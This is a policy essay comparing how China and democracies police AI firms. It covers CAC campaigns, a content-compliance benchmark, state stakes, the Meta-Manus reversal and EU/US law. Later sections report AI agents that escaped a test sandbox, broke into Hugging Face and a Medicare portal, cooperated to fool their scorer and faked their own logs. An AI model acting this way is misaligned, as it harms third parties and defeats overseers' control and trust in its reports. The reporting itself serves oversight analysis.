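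This embarrassed ByteDance and shows that even a leading company can face enforcement. But the products kept operating. The published cases include no large fine on a leading AI developer under the AI rules, and no forced closure of its main chatbot. In the campaign's second phase, officials pressed the companies behind Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie to check how well their chatbots blocked material harmful to children. The official notice then listed all four among the platforms that had tightened their controls. In the notice for the first phase, officials praised Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek for similar work.

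Small firms have lost products for comparable failings. In November 2025, two months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC acted against a batch of apps over missing labels, and the measures included removal from app stores, according to Bird & Bird. Defenders of the system would say that leading developers employ compliance staff, talk to the CAC regularly and correct problems before officials need to take drastic action, while critics would say that officials spare companies the country needs, and they could both be right. Beijing showed in its crackdown on technology firms from 2020 to 2022 that it was willing to hurt very large companies, but it mainly used competition, finance and data rules.

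### How well the models obey

If the leading developers escape punishment because they comply, their models should do well on tests of the content rules. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers, at Tongji University in Shanghai, put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. They took 2,100 from an existing Chinese safety test and wrote the other 203, about the country's constitution, with the help of legal scholars.

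Three AI models, one each from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, judged by majority vote whether each answer met China's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI. Legal experts corrected a sample of the models' mistakes, and the models received written guidance based on those corrections. On 249 other answers, the models' majority verdict matched that of three experts 98.8% of the time. The experts agreed less with one another, scoring 0.61 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even lawyers, then, found it hard to tell exactly which answers broke the rules.

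Cui and colleagues give exact compliance rates for ten of the models:

| Chinese models | Compliant answers | Other models | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude-4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma2-27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 86.4% | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% |

Claude scored highest, although its developer, Anthropic, does not offer it in China. Much of the test covers things that developers everywhere try to prevent, such as discrimination and help with crime, so a good average is weak evidence that Chinese enforcement works. The low scores of DeepSeek-7B and Yi-34B are also weak evidence that it fails, because DeepSeek-7B is a small model, far from DeepSeek's best, and Yi-34B came out before the 2024 requirements.

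The effect of Chinese pressure is clearer in the detailed results. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on questions about the constitution and "core socialist values", where foreign developers have little reason to train for the official answer. Chinese models also kept to the rules more often in a separate test, in which researchers told models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse. Compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% among the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% among the others. Chinese developers have evidently worked to obey the content rules, though the benchmark cannot separate the effect of fear of punishment from that of the filing tests.

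Even Qwen3 broke the rules on about one question in fifty. Public chatbots also use keyword filters, which may lower their failure rate, but a determined inspector could probably find a violation at every leading company. The CAC must therefore be choosing which failures to punish.

### Why a strong state works in bursts

*Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), a study of Chinese pollution control by the political scientist Denise van der Kamp, explains why a government with so much power might police in sudden waves. It describes "blunt force regulation", in which officials close or even demolish whole groups of factories, including some that obey the rules. Ordinary regulation requires an inspector to measure each factory's emissions, choose a suitable penalty and come back to check. The inspector's superiors cannot easily tell whether a lenient decision was reasonable or a favour to a local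 company. An order to close every factory of a certain kind by a certain date leaves the inspector almost nothing to decide, and superiors only have to check whether the factories are still running.

Blunt force destroys good businesses along with bad ones and gives factory owners less reason to invest in cleaner equipment. On van der Kamp's account, a government accepts this damage because it cannot supervise its own officials and firms case by case. If so, mass closures are a sign of ample force and poor supervision, although an admirer of Chinese enforcement might see nearly the opposite in them.

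The AI campaigns fit this account only in part. Provincial offices had broad targets and reported results that Beijing could count, which gave them a reason to remove many small products. But officials also let companies correct faults, and Zhejiang's office drew up a separate compliance plan for each major platform. There is no evidence that the CAC closed law-abiding AI services wholesale, as local governments did with factories. The nearest equivalent would be an app store that rejected every AI app without a filing. Officials could easily verify that, but it would also shut out harmless apps whose owners could not manage the paperwork.

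The owner of an unfiled app can also wait out a campaign if its length is known in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the owner earns 30,000 yuan a month from the app and would lose 100,000 if officials removed it. If the chance of removal is normally 2% a month, the expected loss is 2,000 yuan and the owner keeps the app online. If a campaign raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss is 40,000 yuan, more than the app earns, so the owner does better to take it down until the campaign ends. Both AI campaigns began in April with a public announcement of how long they would last, so owners could plan this way.

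Research on other campaigns gives some support to the reply that they can reset behaviour. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns in several countries and found that offending had fallen at first in 15 of them. The effect usually faded, sometimes during the crackdown, but in some places offending stayed lower for a while after it ended. Sherman suggested short crackdowns that rotate between targets, so that offenders never know when the police will return. The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij was more doubtful in a 2006 study of Chinese environmental campaigns. He found that they could force strict enforcement for a time, but that it was hard to sustain.

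For AI, the best evidence of a reset is the rise in registrations through the lighter route for apps built on a filed model. Companies completed 68 of these registrations in May and June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), then 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. The rise came just after a campaign against unfiled services, and companies that register stay on the list after the campaign ends. But registrations had jumped before without an AI campaign, when the total rose by 129 in two months, from 306 at the start of November 2025 to 435 at the end of December. The campaign probably contributed to the 2026 increase, but industry growth could account for much of it.

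The labelling cases give less support to the idea of a reset. After the action against apps in November 2025, the CAC penalised 13,421 accounts in February 2026 over unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). ByteDance's products followed in April, the campaign took up labels again in May, and the Sichuan company was an example in September. These actions show that officials do not simply stop work between campaigns, but also that they were still finding the same breach a year after the labelling rules took effect, although some offenders were new.

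A government can tolerate gaps between inspection campaigns when the breach is a missing label, because inspectors who find it six months late can still have it corrected. Rules on dangerous capabilities would allow much less delay, because a company could train a dangerous model and irreversibly release its weights between campaigns. The 2026 campaign came closest to such rules when the CAC praised MiniMax for stopping people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software, but that concerned the use of a public product. The official notices on the two phases do not mention inspecting models still in training.

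## Party cells, state shareholdings and direct orders to firms

CAC officials inspect companies from outside, usually before a launch or during a campaign. The Chinese state also has channels inside companies and direct contact with their leaders. The Communist Party has organisations in private firms, state funds hold small stakes with special rights, and officials can summon a founder to a meeting or stop a researcher from going abroad. These channels don't depend on a product launch, so in principle they could apply to a model that a company is still training, which the filing procedure does not cover.

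### Party cells

Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full Party members is supposed to form a Party organisation, or party cell. Chinese company law requires firms to provide what the cell needs for its activities. At the end of 2017, the Party reported cells in about 1.9 million non-state firms, which it said was 73% of all such firms. That implies a total of only 2.6 million, but China then had more than 20 million registered private companies, so the Party must have left out most small firms. An AI developer with hundreds of engineers will nearly always have enough Party members for a cell.

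In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before management takes them. A cell in a private company has a weaker role. Under the Party constitution, it guides the firm in obeying the law and supervises its compliance, but it is also supposed to promote the firm's healthy development. It has no general power to veto a product or halt a training run, but its secretary can pass on messages from the local Party committee and report back to it.

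The clearest evidence that the Party's presence changes how firms behave comes from state-owned companies. In a 2013 study of listed state firms, Ma Lianfu and colleagues found that firms tended to employ more surplus staff and pay their executives less where Party committee members also sat on the board or in management. Because the state already owned these firms, the finding may not apply to private ones.

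The evidence on private firms is thinner. The legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied the charters of listed companies after 2015, when the Party began pressing state firms to write the Party into their governance. Most state firms did, but few private firms followed. A charter shows only what a company is willing to declare. In 2008 Li Hongbin and colleagues used a national survey to show that private firms performed better, and got loans more easily, if their owners belonged to the Party. That finding concerns owners, not Party cells, but it suggests that a company may value its Party ties for the favours they bring.

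ByteDance had a Party committee by 2017. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, over vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised stronger Party work and thousands more content reviewers. The company changed its conduct after the regulators' order, its own Party committee having either missed the problem or failed to fix it.

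### Shares with special rights

A golden share is a small state holding, often 1%, with rights far beyond its size, such as a board seat or a veto. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), traces the idea in China to a 2013 Party proposal for state-owned media firms. The state has since extended it to private technology companies. The vetoes can cover investment direction and executive appointments.

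In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund controlled by the CAC, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of that subsidiary's three directors. TikTok has said the arrangement was necessary for a Chinese news licence and does not affect ByteDance's business abroad. In January 2023 company records showed a similar 1% holding in an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Cheng and Lim also report small holdings by the CAC's fund in Tencent subsidiaries.

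The state evidently designed these stakes with content in mind, since it bought into the companies that run news, video and browsers. A director at such a subsidiary may learn a lot about how it moderates videos. Whether that director also hears about the training of the group's next language model depends on which subsidiary trains it and what managers bring to the board, and the companies publish neither.

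Larger holdings are uncommon. Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the Ministry of Science and Technology had named "AI national champions", firms with a leading role in some field of AI, and found an average state holding of 6.17%. But ten of the 15 had no state equity, and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounted for nearly half the total. The other holdings were 23.72% in Yitu, 13.43% in Ping An, 13.25% in iFlytek and 0.56% in Qihoo 360.

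The figures understate the state's shareholdings because they cover only each group's listed parent or main operating company. Tencent and Alibaba Cloud are therefore listed at zero, although the CAC's fund holds shares in subsidiaries of both groups. The list also omits DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance because the ministry chose its champions between 2017 and 2019, before chatbots became popular.

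A minority state shareholding can bring a seat on a company's strategy committee. When the state-owned operator China Mobile bought into iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, it received a seat on a new strategic committee that advises on research priorities and major investments. It also promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman and Party secretary of a Shenzhen state investment company sits on the board and its strategy committee. Ping An reported that it had adopted all the committee's suggestions in 2024, but did not report which members had made them.

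Cheng and Lim conclude that the state usually leaves daily business to private managers and influences large strategic choices, partly because the managers learn to anticipate what officials want. They call this relationship collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". Their evidence supports that description less well than it supports the division of labour, because shareholding figures don't measure how free managers feel to refuse. A director representing a 1% state shareholding would be easy to outvote in most companies, but managers may listen more carefully if the state can also summon the founder or withhold a filing number.

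### Money more than commands

Local governments also influence firms by paying for what they want. Cheng and Lim describe the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer, and find that as regulators, local officials rely more on subsidies, tax relief and cheap land than on commands. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research and the training of AI models, and another 200 million to encourage their use. Guizhou, a poorer province with plentiful hydropower, attracted data centres from Tencent and Alibaba Cloud with cheap electricity and land.

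Officials can also reward a company by relaxing the rules. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for them. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them in the city, and one hit a pedestrian, which led to new questions about safety and insurance.

The state does give detailed orders when it is a buyer. Its contracts limit what a company may do with government data, and companies often train their systems on public, synthetic or private data instead. A city could also require firms to pass safety tests to receive contracts and subsidies. But Cheng and Lim's examples reward growth, research and early use of new technology. Officials also earn promotion for these things, so a company that slowed down to test a model more thoroughly might disappoint the city officials paying for its computers.

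### Summonses and travel limits

The most routine direct order is the regulatory interview, or *yuetan*, which officials also use during campaigns. The CAC set out a procedure for it in 2015, at first for news websites. A company that ignores the interview can expect a penalty, though the interview itself is not one.

A summons can also bring out information. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, a company under inspection must explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithm works. An official who summons a founder can also ask about models that the measures do not cover. Officials have used such meetings to raise subjects ranging from missing labels to the purchase of Nvidia chips. The effect is hard to measure because the CAC seldom publishes what a company promised or whether anyone checked.

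Limits on travel put pressure on individuals. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies had begun requiring some leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Beijing had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, according to ThePrint, which carried a longer version of the story.

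The travel restrictions were apparently meant to keep technology and expertise in China. A researcher who needs permission to fly to a conference has a strong reason not to anger officials, which could help the state enforce any rule, including one on safety. But the restrictions could also weaken enforcement, because researchers who cannot travel freely have fewer chances to compare safety methods with foreign colleagues or to tell anyone abroad that their employer is breaking an agreement.

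### Meta's purchase of Manus

The best-documented use of these powers on an AI company involves Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as research and coding. According to Chambers' legal analysis, *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at a Beijing company called Butterfly Effect developed the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023, released Manus in March 2025, and moved their headquarters and most of their China-based staff to Singapore in mid-2025.

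On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the AI startup Manus. It did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) noted that the Wall Street Journal had put it at more than $2 billion. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with the laws on export control and technology transfer, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson did not accuse the company of breaking those laws.

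In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave the country. The Financial Times broke the story, and Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) adds that both were based in Singapore. They could still travel within China, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance and not a formal exit ban, though the distinction probably made little difference to two people whose homes and company were abroad. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was unaware of the matter.

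On 27 April, in a single sentence, the planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and required the parties "to withdraw the acquisition transaction", as translated in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) attributes the decision to the office for security reviews of foreign investment, which the agency hosts.

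### The legal basis

Formally, Meta's purchase of Manus was an American company buying a Singaporean one. However, China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly", and the country's 2021 security review rules apply to important information technology and key technologies when the foreigner gains control. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that control under these rules includes the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even with less than half of the shares. If reviewers find a threat to national security after a deal has closed, they can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before it.

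The decision referred to the "Manus project" rather than to a particular company. Chambers infers that officials treated the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous history, so relocating did not make the project foreign. Her inference is plausible, but the decision gave no reasons and the law allows no appeal. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks technology export controls and the movement of Chinese data were probably among the main concerns. Chambers is more cautious because officials never publicly found that Manus had broken those laws, and the relevant entry in the export catalogue covers only some language technologies designed for Chinese and minority languages.

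The review rules allow a company to consult officials, change its plans or accept conditions before a decision. Chambers suspects such talks took place and failed. No public document confirms this, so other founders cannot tell which concession might have saved the deal.

### Undoing the deal

Meta obeyed, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to wind the product down, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again. The next day, Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that a group of earlier investors had paid Meta $2 billion for the company. Benchmark, the American venture firm that had been the largest shareholder, did not take part. According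 to a person close to Manus, Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest shareholder.

Singapore raised no objection. One of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had broken no local law and that a company's home government decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* reported that in November the same office also barred the Japanese company SoftBank from buying ABB's robotics business in China.

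The case strongly supports one part of the claim about authoritarian states. Within about seven and a half months of the announcement, Beijing had reversed a roughly $2 billion sale between two companies outside its territory. Chambers compares this with TikTok, the same problem in reverse. The American government ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business in August 2020, and a joint venture settled the matter in January 2026. TikTok was much larger, with about 170 million American users, and ByteDance could go to court. But the courts don't explain all of the delay, because the president repeatedly postponed enforcement after the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

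The breach was easy to find, however, because Meta had announced the purchase publicly. Manus had also moved its headquarters to Singapore openly months earlier, and officials took no known action until an American buyer appeared. They then tightened the rules on investment abroad from 1 July 2026, according to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026). Training a forbidden model would be harder to detect, because the company would have no reason to announce it.

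Officials could also see whether the parties had obeyed, at least on ownership, but the technical part was harder. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus said it would delete data that some customers had generated since the sale and let them restore their own copies two days later. That may satisfy a regulator concerned about what Meta holds. But Meta's engineers cannot give back what they learned about the product while Meta owned it, and an outside inspector would struggle to prove that no copy of the code or data remained.

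### What an insider could tell the state

The Party's presence inside companies might help detect this sort of hidden work. Training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money. A state-appointed director might see the budget, and Party members among the engineers might hear that a test had gone badly. An outside regulator would normally learn of either only if the company chose to report it. A Party secretary could raise the alarm before the model was released, without needing a warrant or a leaked document.

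This is a serious argument, and democracies have no close equivalent, though they can protect employees who report wrongdoing. But the argument depends on the insider being independent of the company, and party secretaries in private firms are often senior managers. A vice-president has held the post at ByteDance, and a senior vice-president at Tencent. They know the business well, but they also share responsibility for its results and would be reporting on their own colleagues. Founders have political roles too. Robin Li of Baidu has used a seat on China's top political advisory body to press for rules that favour driverless cars, while Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature, according to Cheng and Lim.

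A party secretary with a background in personnel or media may also lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, even if they know that a large training run is under way. Engineers could judge this better, but they would have to recognise the danger and be willing to risk their jobs by reporting it.

The Party also wants its AI companies to succeed, so its secretary inside a company has to promote that success as well as safety. After the Manus order, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, by the state-linked commentator Yuyuan Tantian, quickly assured companies that they could still expand abroad. If a secretary hears much more often that the country must catch up with the United States than that models must be safe, they will probably conclude that catching up matters more.

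In the earlier example, officials noticed one breach in five and punished one in ten of those, so cheating had an expected cost of 40 million yuan and a gain of 50 million. Suppose an insider raised the chance of noticing a breach to three in five. If officials still punished one in ten of the breaches they noticed, the expected cost would rise to 120 million and the company would comply. But if closer ties made officials more forgiving, and they punished only one in thirty, the expected cost would fall back to 40 million and the company would cheat, even though the state noticed more breaches.

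No published case shows a party cell or a state-appointed director reporting a dangerous AI model. A successful report might well stay secret, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence against the value of these insiders. But without such cases, a foreign government would have to take their value on trust.

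## How democracies police AI firms

Democratic governments rely more on fines and lawsuits after something has gone wrong than on checks beforehand. Officials in Europe and America seldom test a chatbot before the public can use it, and no democratic government has a Party secretary inside an AI company. Governments often depend on others, such as victims, journalists, employees and independent researchers, to discover problems. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into other organisations' computers. The dates of those break-ins and of what followed show roughly how fast this arrangement works.

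### What regulators can order

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer and access to its model, which it can test itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

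The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum under California's SB 53. The Commission enforces the rules for these models itself, whereas EU data law leaves many of the biggest cases to Ireland's regulator.

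These powers are four months old, and the Commission works slowly. It opened a case against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, the first fine on an AI developer would come in 2028. Developers that already had models on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

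Legislators have postponed several of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, revised the dates. The Commission had proposed waiting until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place.

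The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that states supply many of the binding rules. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires companies to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, which China's filing procedure generally does not cover. But SB 53 does not give the state power to inspect these models or stop their use.

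New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Federal officials have few powers designed for AI. A June 2026 order set up voluntary testing of frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can examine any model that is free to download, including Chinese ones, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. When the government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, it used export controls.

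Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would change this, though one is still a discussion draft and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as China does for public chatbots. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the nearest democratic equivalent to a state-appointed director but with a clearer duty to look for danger. Most of that bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Companies worried about competition from China may lobby to weaken all three bills.

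### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and the other was an internal research model. OpenAI ran copies of both as agents in closed environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

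According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

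OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package server, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents escaped through a different flaw the next day.

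Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about another attack, this time by agents on its own research systems. While tracing that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They called Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

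California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a different account in a lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which alleges that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI found the credentials but needed Hugging Face's records to understand them. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

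People familiar with the investigation told journalists that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI's own dates show a week between the end of the intrusion and the call to Hugging Face, which fits their account.

The table counts days from 11 July, when the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

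| Date (2026) | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the research model | 14 |
| 4 August | MLex reports that 15 states have told OpenAI to keep its records | 24 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 44 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | 46 |
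| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 81 |
| 16 November | California sues | 128 |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public, and OpenAI took the first strong measure. OpenAI also said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It made both decisions before Alabama issued its subpoena. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and may have been influenced by fear of what states, customers and future shareholders might do, but no court had yet required it to act.

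The new laws barely applied to the incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it did here. The EU's Act mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market, and the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, was not one of them.

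### An outside review on the company's terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

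The review corrected the company's account on at least one important point. OpenAI wrote that the agents had been looking for solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and hundreds cooperated on methods of cheating that would help them all. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

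The three researchers saw far more than Chinese officials are known to get from companies, which is mainly test results and user accounts for trying out a chatbot. But OpenAI decided what they could investigate, agreeing to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the last week. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, or the later attack on its own systems, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. On the day both reports appeared, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out the narrow range of dates.

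The researchers also had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first offered two, then invited them back twice. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services to get through the material. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol's assessments often reflected the point of view of the agents it was judging and may have made them look better than they were. The researchers could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

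OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, some readers on the forum LessWrong objected that no other industry would call such a review independent, since future access depends on the company's goodwill. One wanted a law to compel investigations like those that follow plane crashes. The concern about incentives has merit, but the report is unusually frank about its own limits and contradicts the company on motive, so it does more than repeat the company's story.

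Even unlimited access would have left some doubt, because agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but better ones would have been harder to find.

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and well before this review appeared, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's earlier report on frontier risks had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers.

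### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The Australian government did not learn about the breach until September.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information appeared to have been taken (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

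The Hugging Face break-in became public within five days of its start because the victim noticed it. In the Medicare case, the government learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out. Part of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew, since after July it went back through millions of records of earlier training and tests. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the time between discovery and reporting.

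Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to reveal delays inside Albanese's own government too. An earlier audit had found that Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Ministers in an authoritarian state would have had less reason to fear that auditors and journalists would publish such embarrassing details.

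Anthropic had a similar delay. In October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam, and the police complained that it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report the incident. Anthropic published its report voluntarily, and the police had apparently not realised that an AI model sent the tip.

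### What prosecutors and courts can force

A state attorney general, a state's chief lawyer, can investigate a company without federal permission. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, ordered OpenAI in early August to keep everything it had about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes destroying evidence riskier, though it yields no information by itself. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. California opened a formal investigation in September and then served its own subpoena, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

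Bonta complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But the investigation did get OpenAI to tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

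The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits those practices produced. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said that it had been sharing information with Bonta's office and would continue to.

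The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading message to a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

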